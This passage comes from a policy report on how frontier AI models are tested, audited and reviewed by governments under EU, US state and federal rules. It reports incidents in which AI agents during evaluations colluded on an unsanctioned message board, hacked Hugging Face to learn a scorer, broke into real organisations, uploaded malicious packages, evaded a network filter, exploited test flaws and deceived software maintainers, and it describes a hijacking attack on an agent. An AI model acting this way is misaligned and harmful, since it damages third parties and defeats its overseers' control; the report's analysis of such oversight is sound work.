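| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "perform model evaluation"; "assess and mitigate" | Developer, to the state of the art | Not specified | Not specified |
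| EU Code of Practice | "conduct at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Developer, within minimum rules | Developer, with a written justification | When the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria |

Even the Code lets signatories set the most important number, the level at which each risk tier begins. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. This prevents a company from using a scale on which its model is already at the top, but the company could still set the next tier far too high.

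Particular tests written into a statute would be out of date within a year or two. A statute can more safely fix the steps of a test and leave the questions and tools to standards that experts revise. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework along these lines, which turns the Code's requirements into a company policy.

### An adequate test, step by step

The company in the opening example wants to know whether its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It begins with a threat scenario, which describes the attacker, his goal and his resources. He might have no laboratory training, a modest budget and six months. The company uses the scenario to decide what to measure. If such a person would most likely fail at troubleshooting experiments, giving the model an exam on troubleshooting is a sensible test. The Code requires scenarios for each risk, as well as open-ended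 testing, because scenarios cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Next the company sets its capability threshold, here 50% on the exam, and records it before anyone sees a score. Otherwise a company whose model scores 61% may find a justification for raising the threshold to 65%. On 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so a model that scores 47% might have a true score of 54%. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for this uncertainty, for later improvements in the model and for people getting around safeguards. To be reasonably confident that the model is below 50%, the company would have to act on any score above about 43%.

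The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. A model often does badly at first because the instructions are poor or because it lacks a tool, such as a search engine, that a real attacker would have. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, which they can do by adjusting its computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Some developers report "pass@5", which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would score 83% on that measure. The measure is appropriate if the attacker can recognise a correct answer, but otherwise it overstates the danger.

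The company needs test results with the safeguards off and on. Testing with refusals switched off measures what the model is able to do, which is also what a thief who took the weights could get from it after removing its refusals. Red-teaming with the safeguards on measures how well they hold up against users' requests. The Code requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. A company that tests only with safeguards on can mistake a dangerous model with good refusals for a harmless one. Both tests should use the version that the company will release, or the nearest version without safeguards.

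A score of 61% is still hard to interpret without a comparison with people who don't have the model. Practising biologists averaged 45%, but the attacker in the scenario isn't a biologist. The most direct comparison is a human uplift trial, which in this case would have novices attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous task with or without the model. The control group should probably have the internet but no AI, since the state laws discount only information people could find from a source other than a foundation model.

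Such trials have to be large. Suppose 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 40 without it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points worse to 33 better, so the result is compatible with no effect. Detecting a real rise from 15% to 30% four times out of five would take about 120 people in each group. The size required helps to explain why the AI Safety Index found no such trial on any flagship model, but a trial costs little compared with training one of these models.

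The decision rule connects the result to an action. Under the Code, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The state laws contain no such rule beyond what a developer promises in its framework. A useful rule is specific enough that two people would apply it the same way. "Above 50%, leadership will consider further mitigations" is too vague, but "Above 50%, no release until the red team has attacked the repaired safeguards for another three weeks and found no working method" is specific enough.

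Finally, the company must test again when something relevant changes. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for producing answers, a serious incident and better methods of evaluation. The last two can make an old result unreliable even if the model hasn't changed. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update its report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

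A signatory is exempt from the six-monthly update and some other duties if it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences, and present no materially different risk scenario and no other known reason for more risk. This exemption saves effort on small variants. But the reference model may be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, as long as the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer may lack such grounds only because it never tested the older model properly.

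### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company repairs its safeguards and the testers then send the model 300 dangerous requests, all of which it refuses. A model that fails occasionally could also refuse all 300, so the result doesn't justify reporting a failure rate of zero.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each request, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1% this is about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so testers can rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. The general shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts:

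95% upper bound ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

If users send a million requests a day like those in the test, a 1% bound on the failure rate allows up to 10,000 failures a day. If only 100 of a service's million daily requests are like those in the test, the same bound allows about one. To limit the rate to one failure per million dangerous requests with the same confidence, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. Automated tests can make that many attempts, but teams of virologists can't.

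The attempts also have to be independent, but they rarely are. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the model may treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 10%.

Even the correct bound understates the risk from adversaries. It applies to requests drawn from the same pool as the test, but attackers look for requests outside that pool. They can also try repeatedly. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it, with a success rate that may be close to 100%, and can publish it. Some harms require only a single success, so the average failure rate over all requests is the wrong figure to use.

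A mandate should require developers to report the failure rate, the number of attempts, how the testers chose them and how much the attempts overlapped. A better measure of safeguards is how much effort skilled attackers need to find a method that works. A regulator learns more about the risk from a determined attacker if told that six experts needed four weeks to succeed than if told that 300 attempts all failed, though the result still depends on which six experts the company hired.

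### How scoring changes the answer

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's attempts. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

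Scoring rules can change a model's result. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 as intended, fails 20, and gets the right answer on the other 30 by exploiting a flaw in the test. It scores 50% if the exploits count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% (50 out of 70) if the testers discard them. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the model can solve tasks as intended should count the exploits as failures, but a cyber risk test may be meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws.

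If a law set its danger threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under one scoring rule and far above it under the others. Developers should therefore set the scoring rule at the same time as the threshold, and publish the results under any reasonable alternative.

Graders make mistakes as well. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, says that another language model often does the grading in automated evaluations. This makes large tests affordable and the grading consistent, but the grader can also repeat the same mistake throughout. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model that should score 47% on the company's exam will appear to score 52% and cross the threshold. Experts should mark a random sample by hand. The guide also treats debugging as part of running an evaluation, since a broken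 tool or a badly formatted answer can look like a lack of ability.

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a reassuring result may not hold in ordinary use.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of cyber abilities caused harm. The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to METR's report of 26 August, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

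The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until four days later, on 20 July, that the agents it was testing were probably responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured. The earliest case was in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious package Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

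In another case, on 20 September, an agent got past a filter on internet addresses during a training run and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

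Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves, and outsiders can't tell how many similar cases went unnoticed or undisclosed. Still, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have recently gone from hypothetical to documented. In the cases above, models gained that access during their developers' own tests and training runs, with no customer involved.

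### When to test

Most duties fall due at release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the report and the model at the same time. New York and Illinois set the same deadline. Their definitions of "deploy" require the developer to make the model available to a third party, and they exclude access that is mainly for evaluation. The exclusion is sensible, because outside testers would otherwise have to wait for a report on tests they had yet to run. But the definitions also allow a developer to test a model and use it internally for months before it must publish the report.

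If a law's reporting duty begins at release, a model kept in-house may never trigger it. In September, Reuters carried a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Under such a law, the developer could keep using the model without reporting on it. The law would also give a company with a worrying result a reason to keep the model in-house, since it could then avoid publishing the result.

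The state laws require a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of that risk. But the developer decides what counts as extensive. And because the laws limit these duties to catastrophic risk, a developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face was not nearly serious enough to be covered.

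The EU's duties start earlier, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Code asks signatories to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The company chooses and justifies these points, which it may define by training compute, stage of development or who has access. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, at a minimum. The Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks also covers a developer's own use of the model. However, a signatory could meet the timetable by running only automated checks until shortly before release, and the EU's duties probably don't apply at all to a model that its developer never intends to place on the EU market.

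Companies could feasibly run a cheap automated test at fixed points during training, although frequent expert red-teaming would be expensive and slow. The giant from the earlier section, whose model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, could test at 10^25 operations and each time the total doubled, for five tests before the end of the run. A clean result halfway through wouldn't show that the finished model is safe, but if the score jumped, the company would know to tighten security before a thief could take the weights, and to examine the model more closely before giving it tools. The September case also supports early checks. Models can now act on computers during reinforcement learning, so a training run can do damage before anyone has evaluated the result.

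The full test is most useful before internal deployment. Once employees start giving the model access to the company's code, its computers and sometimes its research on the next model, a dangerous model can do harm even if the public never sees it. Testing at release is too late to prevent that harm. The AI Safety Index gives the example of OpenAI, which admitted that its outside testing had finished only after broad internal use.

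Developers object that they can't learn about a model without using it, and that a long test before any use would stop research. This objection is fair against a strict ban on use before testing, but weaker against staged access, in which a small, named group works with the model on isolated machines and logs what it does. The full test would come before the company gave the model to most of its staff, connected it to the internet or let it change important code without review. A statute should name such events, because a company can recognise "extensive" use only after it has happened.

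The model would still need a separate test before release, because safeguards often change late and millions of users will try things that employees didn't. If the company had already measured the model's abilities, this test could be shorter and focus on the final safeguards and anything else that had changed since.

Testing before release cannot permanently establish how dangerous a model is, because users invent new attacks, developers add tools, and better elicitation uncovers abilities the model already had. METR argues that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. The Code therefore requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market, using sources that range from users' complaints to known malware. Monitoring is a poor substitute for earlier tests, since it detects some dangers only after they have hurt someone.

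### Making the tests safe

A duty to test for cyber abilities requires running dangerous software, and the incidents suggest that developers underestimated the risk. The Code's security commitments treat a model as a possible insider threat, but their stated aim is to prevent unauthorised access to models, unauthorised release and theft. A mandate should also protect third parties.

A rule could require the developer to block outside connections by default and have someone outside the evaluation team try to break out of the test environment before the model is tested there. Staff with authority to stop the run should monitor it live, and the developer should limit how many agents run at once. People who didn't design the test should review the log of outgoing connections. In the Hugging Face attack, such a review might have helped OpenAI discover its own role sooner than a week after the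 attack ended.

Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it is, in which case the test will miss the danger it was meant to find. Developers can build replicas of real networks, with invented companies and copies of common software, but good replicas are expensive and a capable model may detect the difference. For the most dangerous abilities, isolated testing is still the better choice, provided the safety margin allows for underestimating the model. A developer should need written permission from the owner before a test touches any real system.

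The law should also let a developer suspend a test that has become unsafe. After its incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks. A rigid statutory deadline would have pushed the company to continue testing. A better rule would allow the delay but, while it lasts, bar the developer from releasing the model or expanding its internal use.

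## Testing by government before release

California, New York, Illinois and the EU leave developers to test their own models and judge the results. A government can instead run the tests itself before release. The United States and the United Kingdom already do this with developers' consent, and a bill in Congress would make it compulsory.

### The American and British institutes

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and by the end of 2024 it had agreements giving it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center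 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As of June, Congress had never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so an administration can probably reorganise or close it without new legislation.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that in July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers detect and block dangerous requests, and ordinary customers can't switch them off, so the institute could measure abilities that customers would rarely see.

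Neither institute can stop a release. A company can decline to submit a model, restrict what the testers do with it, or release it before they finish. If the testers dislike a result, they can warn the company, tell other officials or publish what they found. A warning puts some pressure on the company, because ignoring it would be hard to justify if the model then caused a disaster.

### The order of June 2026

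Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a second route for government testing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
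2. The director of the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is partly to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

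The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The 30-day period is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. It also ends when the model is released to trusted partners. The public release may come weeks later, and the developer may change the model in between.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't use it to hold the government to its side of the arrangement.

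Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the "significant institutional architecture" it builds. That architecture may be the order's most lasting effect, because a benchmark and a review process would already exist if Congress wanted to make testing compulsory.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the procedure with developers. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with the companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part, and Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

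As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the text of its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The dated milestones the White House announced in December concern the Accord, a separate document.

Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. People briefed on the August meeting gave its main terms to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but defines neither term. Officials from various agencies would review the models, and they want them as close to public release as possible. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access.

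Testers who examine a nearly finished model see roughly the safeguards that users will face. But by then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and there is less time to fix problems before the launch. The limit on employees' access, if it works as described, would restrict internal deployment during the review, which no American state law does directly.

The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Nolan points out that it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Chinese developers would probably not have submitted their models anyway, and American officials can download and test them after release. These reasons don't justify excluding American open models, whose developers could have been asked to submit them before release.

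Even the participants are unsure of the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reports that companies sent in changes to a draft, but the White House did not let them copy or photograph the final version, so they are working largely from memory. At the time of the report, it was still unclear how a company should approach the government, who would review its model and which models were covered. One source described the government's definition of a new frontier model as telling developers that they would know one when they made it.

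With a definition like that, nobody can show that a company failed to submit a model it should have. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published questions. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing which office reviews a model and how long the review takes.

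### The American AI Security Act

The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November would make NSA review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials. Developers would have to submit covered models and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans before the first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider remit than the June order's.

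The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA would also have full access to the model, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Allowing developers to release a model when the agency misses its deadline could undo much of this. A separate proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations has a similar exception, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The same would be true of the NSA. A busy agency would let models through by default, and a developer could add to the delay by sending incomplete records. Starting the review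 period only when the submission is complete would prevent this, provided the agency has to say within a few days what is missing.

Under the opposite default, no release until the review ends, government understaffing would delay developers' releases. If the delays were severe, the rule could become a moratorium that no one had voted for. A middle course would let a developer whose review is late release the model to a limited group of customers, and to the public after a further fixed period, unless the agency had described a specific danger in writing.

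If the NSA recommends that a developer retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability, the retrained model might count as substantially modified and need a new review of up to 60 days. That would give the developer a reason to choose the smallest fix that the NSA will accept. The regulations could avoid this by limiting the second review to what the fix changed.

The bill also gives the NSA considerable discretion, because a recommendation that a developer must follow before release is close to a licence condition. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes such rules, told Nolan that even the voluntary framework was a "de facto licensing regime". That seems overstated, since companies can decline to take part, but it would fairly describe the bill.

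### The Commission's power under Article 92

European law has no scheduled government test before release. Article 92 of the AI Act instead lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested from the provider isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also investigate a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission.

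The Commission may demand access to the model through the programming interface that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including source code. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

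Providers can decline an evaluation in the United States or Britain, but not under Article 92, which also sets no 30-day limit after which the Commission must stop. A provider can still release its model without waiting for an evaluation. Article 92 doesn't clearly limit evaluations to models already on sale, though the Commission would need to know enough about an unreleased model to justify evaluating it.

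### One release under three systems

Suppose the invented giant has a new closed model that every regime covers. It plans to give the model to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 45. The model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants, an ability the giant's own tests missed. An American government tester given access on day 0 would discover the ability on day 20. In Europe, the scientific panel raises the alarm on day 75. The middle column assumes the bill has become law.

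| Day | June 2026 order | American AI Security Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Giant may offer the model for testing | Giant must submit the model and its records | Giant carries out its own assessment |
| 20 | Testers warn the giant | NSA begins drafting recommendations | No government test under way |
| 30 | Access ends; partners receive the model if the giant goes ahead | NSA issues its recommendations or extends the review | No government test under way |
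| 45 | Public release if the giant goes ahead | Release if the giant has carried out the recommendations; none during an extension | Public release |
| 60 | No further step | An extended review ends; if the NSA hasn't finished, the giant may release | No government test under way |
| 75 | No further step | No further step unless the giant substantially modifies the model | Panel issues an alert; Commission can demand access |
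| Later | Government can ask for changes | New review of any substantially modified version | Commission can seek repairs, restrictions or a recall |

Under the order, the company decides whether the weak result stops the release. Under the bill, the NSA can hold the model back from day 20 onwards, but it has to turn its discovery into recommendations in time. If it extended the review and finished the recommendations on day 62, the company could already have released the model on day 60.

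The Commission can act on an evaluation's result however late it arrives, but the public has already had the model for a month by the time of the alert, and the evaluation would take longer still. A late recall prevents further harm from a hosted model but would achieve very little for an open-weight one. This is an argument for adding a scheduled test to EU law, at least for open releases.

### What government testers can find

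The best argument for government testing is that officials can hold security clearances. Gottheimer contends that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. An official who knows which routes to a nerve agent have defeated past weapons programmes can write a much more revealing test than someone working from published papers. Secret questions also can't leak into a model's training data. In July, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

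But a classified result is harder to act on. The company can't repeat the test or show that the scoring was wrong, and an engineer without a clearance may learn only that the model did too well on something. The June order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves open how much they will be told. Government testers need a way to turn classified findings into unclassified instructions that engineers can follow.

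There is little published evidence of what government testers have found, though some of it is good. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent's instructions could take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The discovery shows the value of a second set of testers, but it doesn't seem to have depended on classified knowledge, so skilled private testers with the same access might have found the flaws too.

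In the British tests of July 2026, the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, manipulated maintainers of real software projects and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they weren't separate incidents. Judging which model behaved worse would also require knowing how often each had the chance to misbehave.

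Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed break-ins by their own models that July. The institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets. They are now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. A law that requires government testing should therefore hold the government to the same containment rules as developers and specify who compensates third parties harmed by a test.

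Tests that record only whether a model completed its task would miss this behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, made a similar point in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can see only by examining every step. A mandate should therefore give the government complete logs of what the model did and enough staff to read them, as well as access to the model.

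### Budgets, staff and delay

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $10 million every two hours. The June order made its new duties subject to the availability of existing funds. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

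A rough calculation shows how quickly compulsory reviews could outgrow the present budget. Epoch AI's median forecast implied about 20 new models above 10^26 operations during 2026. If each review lasts 30 days, the average number under way at once is:

20 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.6

If each model also has four substantial modifications in the year, there are 100 reviews, with about 8 under way at any time. Extending every review to 60 days would raise that to about 16. Suppose each review needs ten specialists who cost $300,000 a year each. Eight simultaneous reviews would then need 80 people and $24 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget, before any computing costs. The NSA is far larger, but it too has few people who can test a frontier model for cyber abilities, and they have other work.

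Thirty days is also a long time in an industry where a rival may release a better model within weeks. Delay reduces safety when the model would help defenders repair their systems. But the review would usually delay release by less than thirty days, because developers already spend weeks testing a nearly finished model and the government could test it at the same time. Reviewing small modifications would be harder to justify, so the regulations could let the NSA clear them in a few days with automated tests and keep its specialists for new models.

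### Political pressure and capture

CAISI's recent history shows that a government tester can be vulnerable to changes in its leadership and oversight. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has been acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

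Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, though none pointed to a case where it had. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A tester with the president's attention is more likely to get a dangerous model delayed, but also more likely to be told not to delay a favoured company's launch. An administration could also use a slow review to punish a company it disliked.

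CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress began asking why in August. CAISI still produces guidance, including ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, issued with the NSA and another agency in October, but this guidance doesn't include results for particular models. While those results stay private, the public can't know whether a developer ignored a warning, and Congress can't easily judge whether the testers are competent. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

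Developers can capture government testing without anyone suppressing a result. The largest developers edited the draft of the August framework, while many of their smaller competitors still don't know what it contains. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source companies fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. The testers also depend on the developers for access, and may hesitate to publish something that would lose them access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but testers could still hope for a job at one of the companies, which can pay several times a government salary.

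Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and the NSA is one of the hardest parts of the government to question. But a civilian agency without cleared staff would lose the main advantage of government testing. Biometric Update reports that the 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department. This is a reasonable compromise because the department's laboratories already employ scientists with clearances for nuclear weapons work. The department answers to the same president as the NSA, though, so a statute would still need to protect the tester's budget and require a dated, written finding for every model.

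The White House is considering a larger role for independent auditors. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its Super Intelligence Force, suggested that they could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If private assessors ran the routine tests, a small government team could concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where classified knowledge matters most, and repeat a random sample of the assessors' tests to check the results.

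## Independent audits and outside testers

Government testers are few, so private firms will probably do most of the routine checking. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would add a licensed assessor for the biggest ones. California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit requires access and patience more than scientific judgement, and two competent auditors with the same records should usually agree. Assessing adequacy is harder, because the assessor has to form her own view of which model abilities are dangerous and how well the safeguards have to work, and experts disagree about both.

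A developer can pass a compliance audit by following a lax framework. Assessing the framework's adequacy isn't enough by itself either, since an assessor might approve a strict framework in March and staff might then skip half of it before a launch in May.

Illinois requires only the compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act uses both a compliance audit and a judgment of adequacy by an independent verification organization (IVO). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, presents this combination as one of the bill's strengths.

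### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley sees a broader shift from companies' own reports towards independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The details below come from the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, and the signed act may differ in places.

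From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. That section also covers transparency reports, summaries of the risks of internal use, and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could complete the audit without checking whether the company had reported a stolen model.

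The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that has hired a few such specialists could qualify. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier developers yet.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. The bill doesn't limit how many years a developer can use the same audit firm, or stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer soon after the audit.

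The developer must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may impose confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The bill doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could reply that "materials" doesn't cover interviews with staff.

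Her report must contain:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit;
5. their conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing them;
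6. the methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls goes a little beyond checking compliance. An auditor could report that the company's safety chief had no power to delay a launch, even if the company never promised that power in its framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

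Officials can ask for access to the report, but the text entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests the legislature expected officials to obtain some. Officials need a clear right to the full report, because the developer chooses the redactions and an official who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether they are justified.

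The bill also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer could sign a contract in January 2028 and receive the report a year later. The bill does not define the period that the audit must cover either, which matters in the first year because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to have it audited. Specifying a twelve-month audit period and requiring the report three or four months after it ends would fix both problems.

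### The federal bill's two reviews

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording. It would be narrower than the Illinois audit, covering only the developer's framework, but the US House of Representatives text gives the auditor "timely access" to personnel and systems as well as records. The first audit would be due a year after enactment. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials receive redacted or full copies. The audit provision mentions redacted copies, while a general rule requires a developer that redacts a publication to send Commerce the full version.

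Very large developers would undergo this audit and also retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would continuously assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations were adequate, including for models used only internally. According to IAPP, a June draft required IVO audits of large developers every six months. The July bill keeps that as the minimum frequency.

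The IVO would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before Commerce saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that plan is enough. By day 30 the developer would have to send Commerce a summary that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

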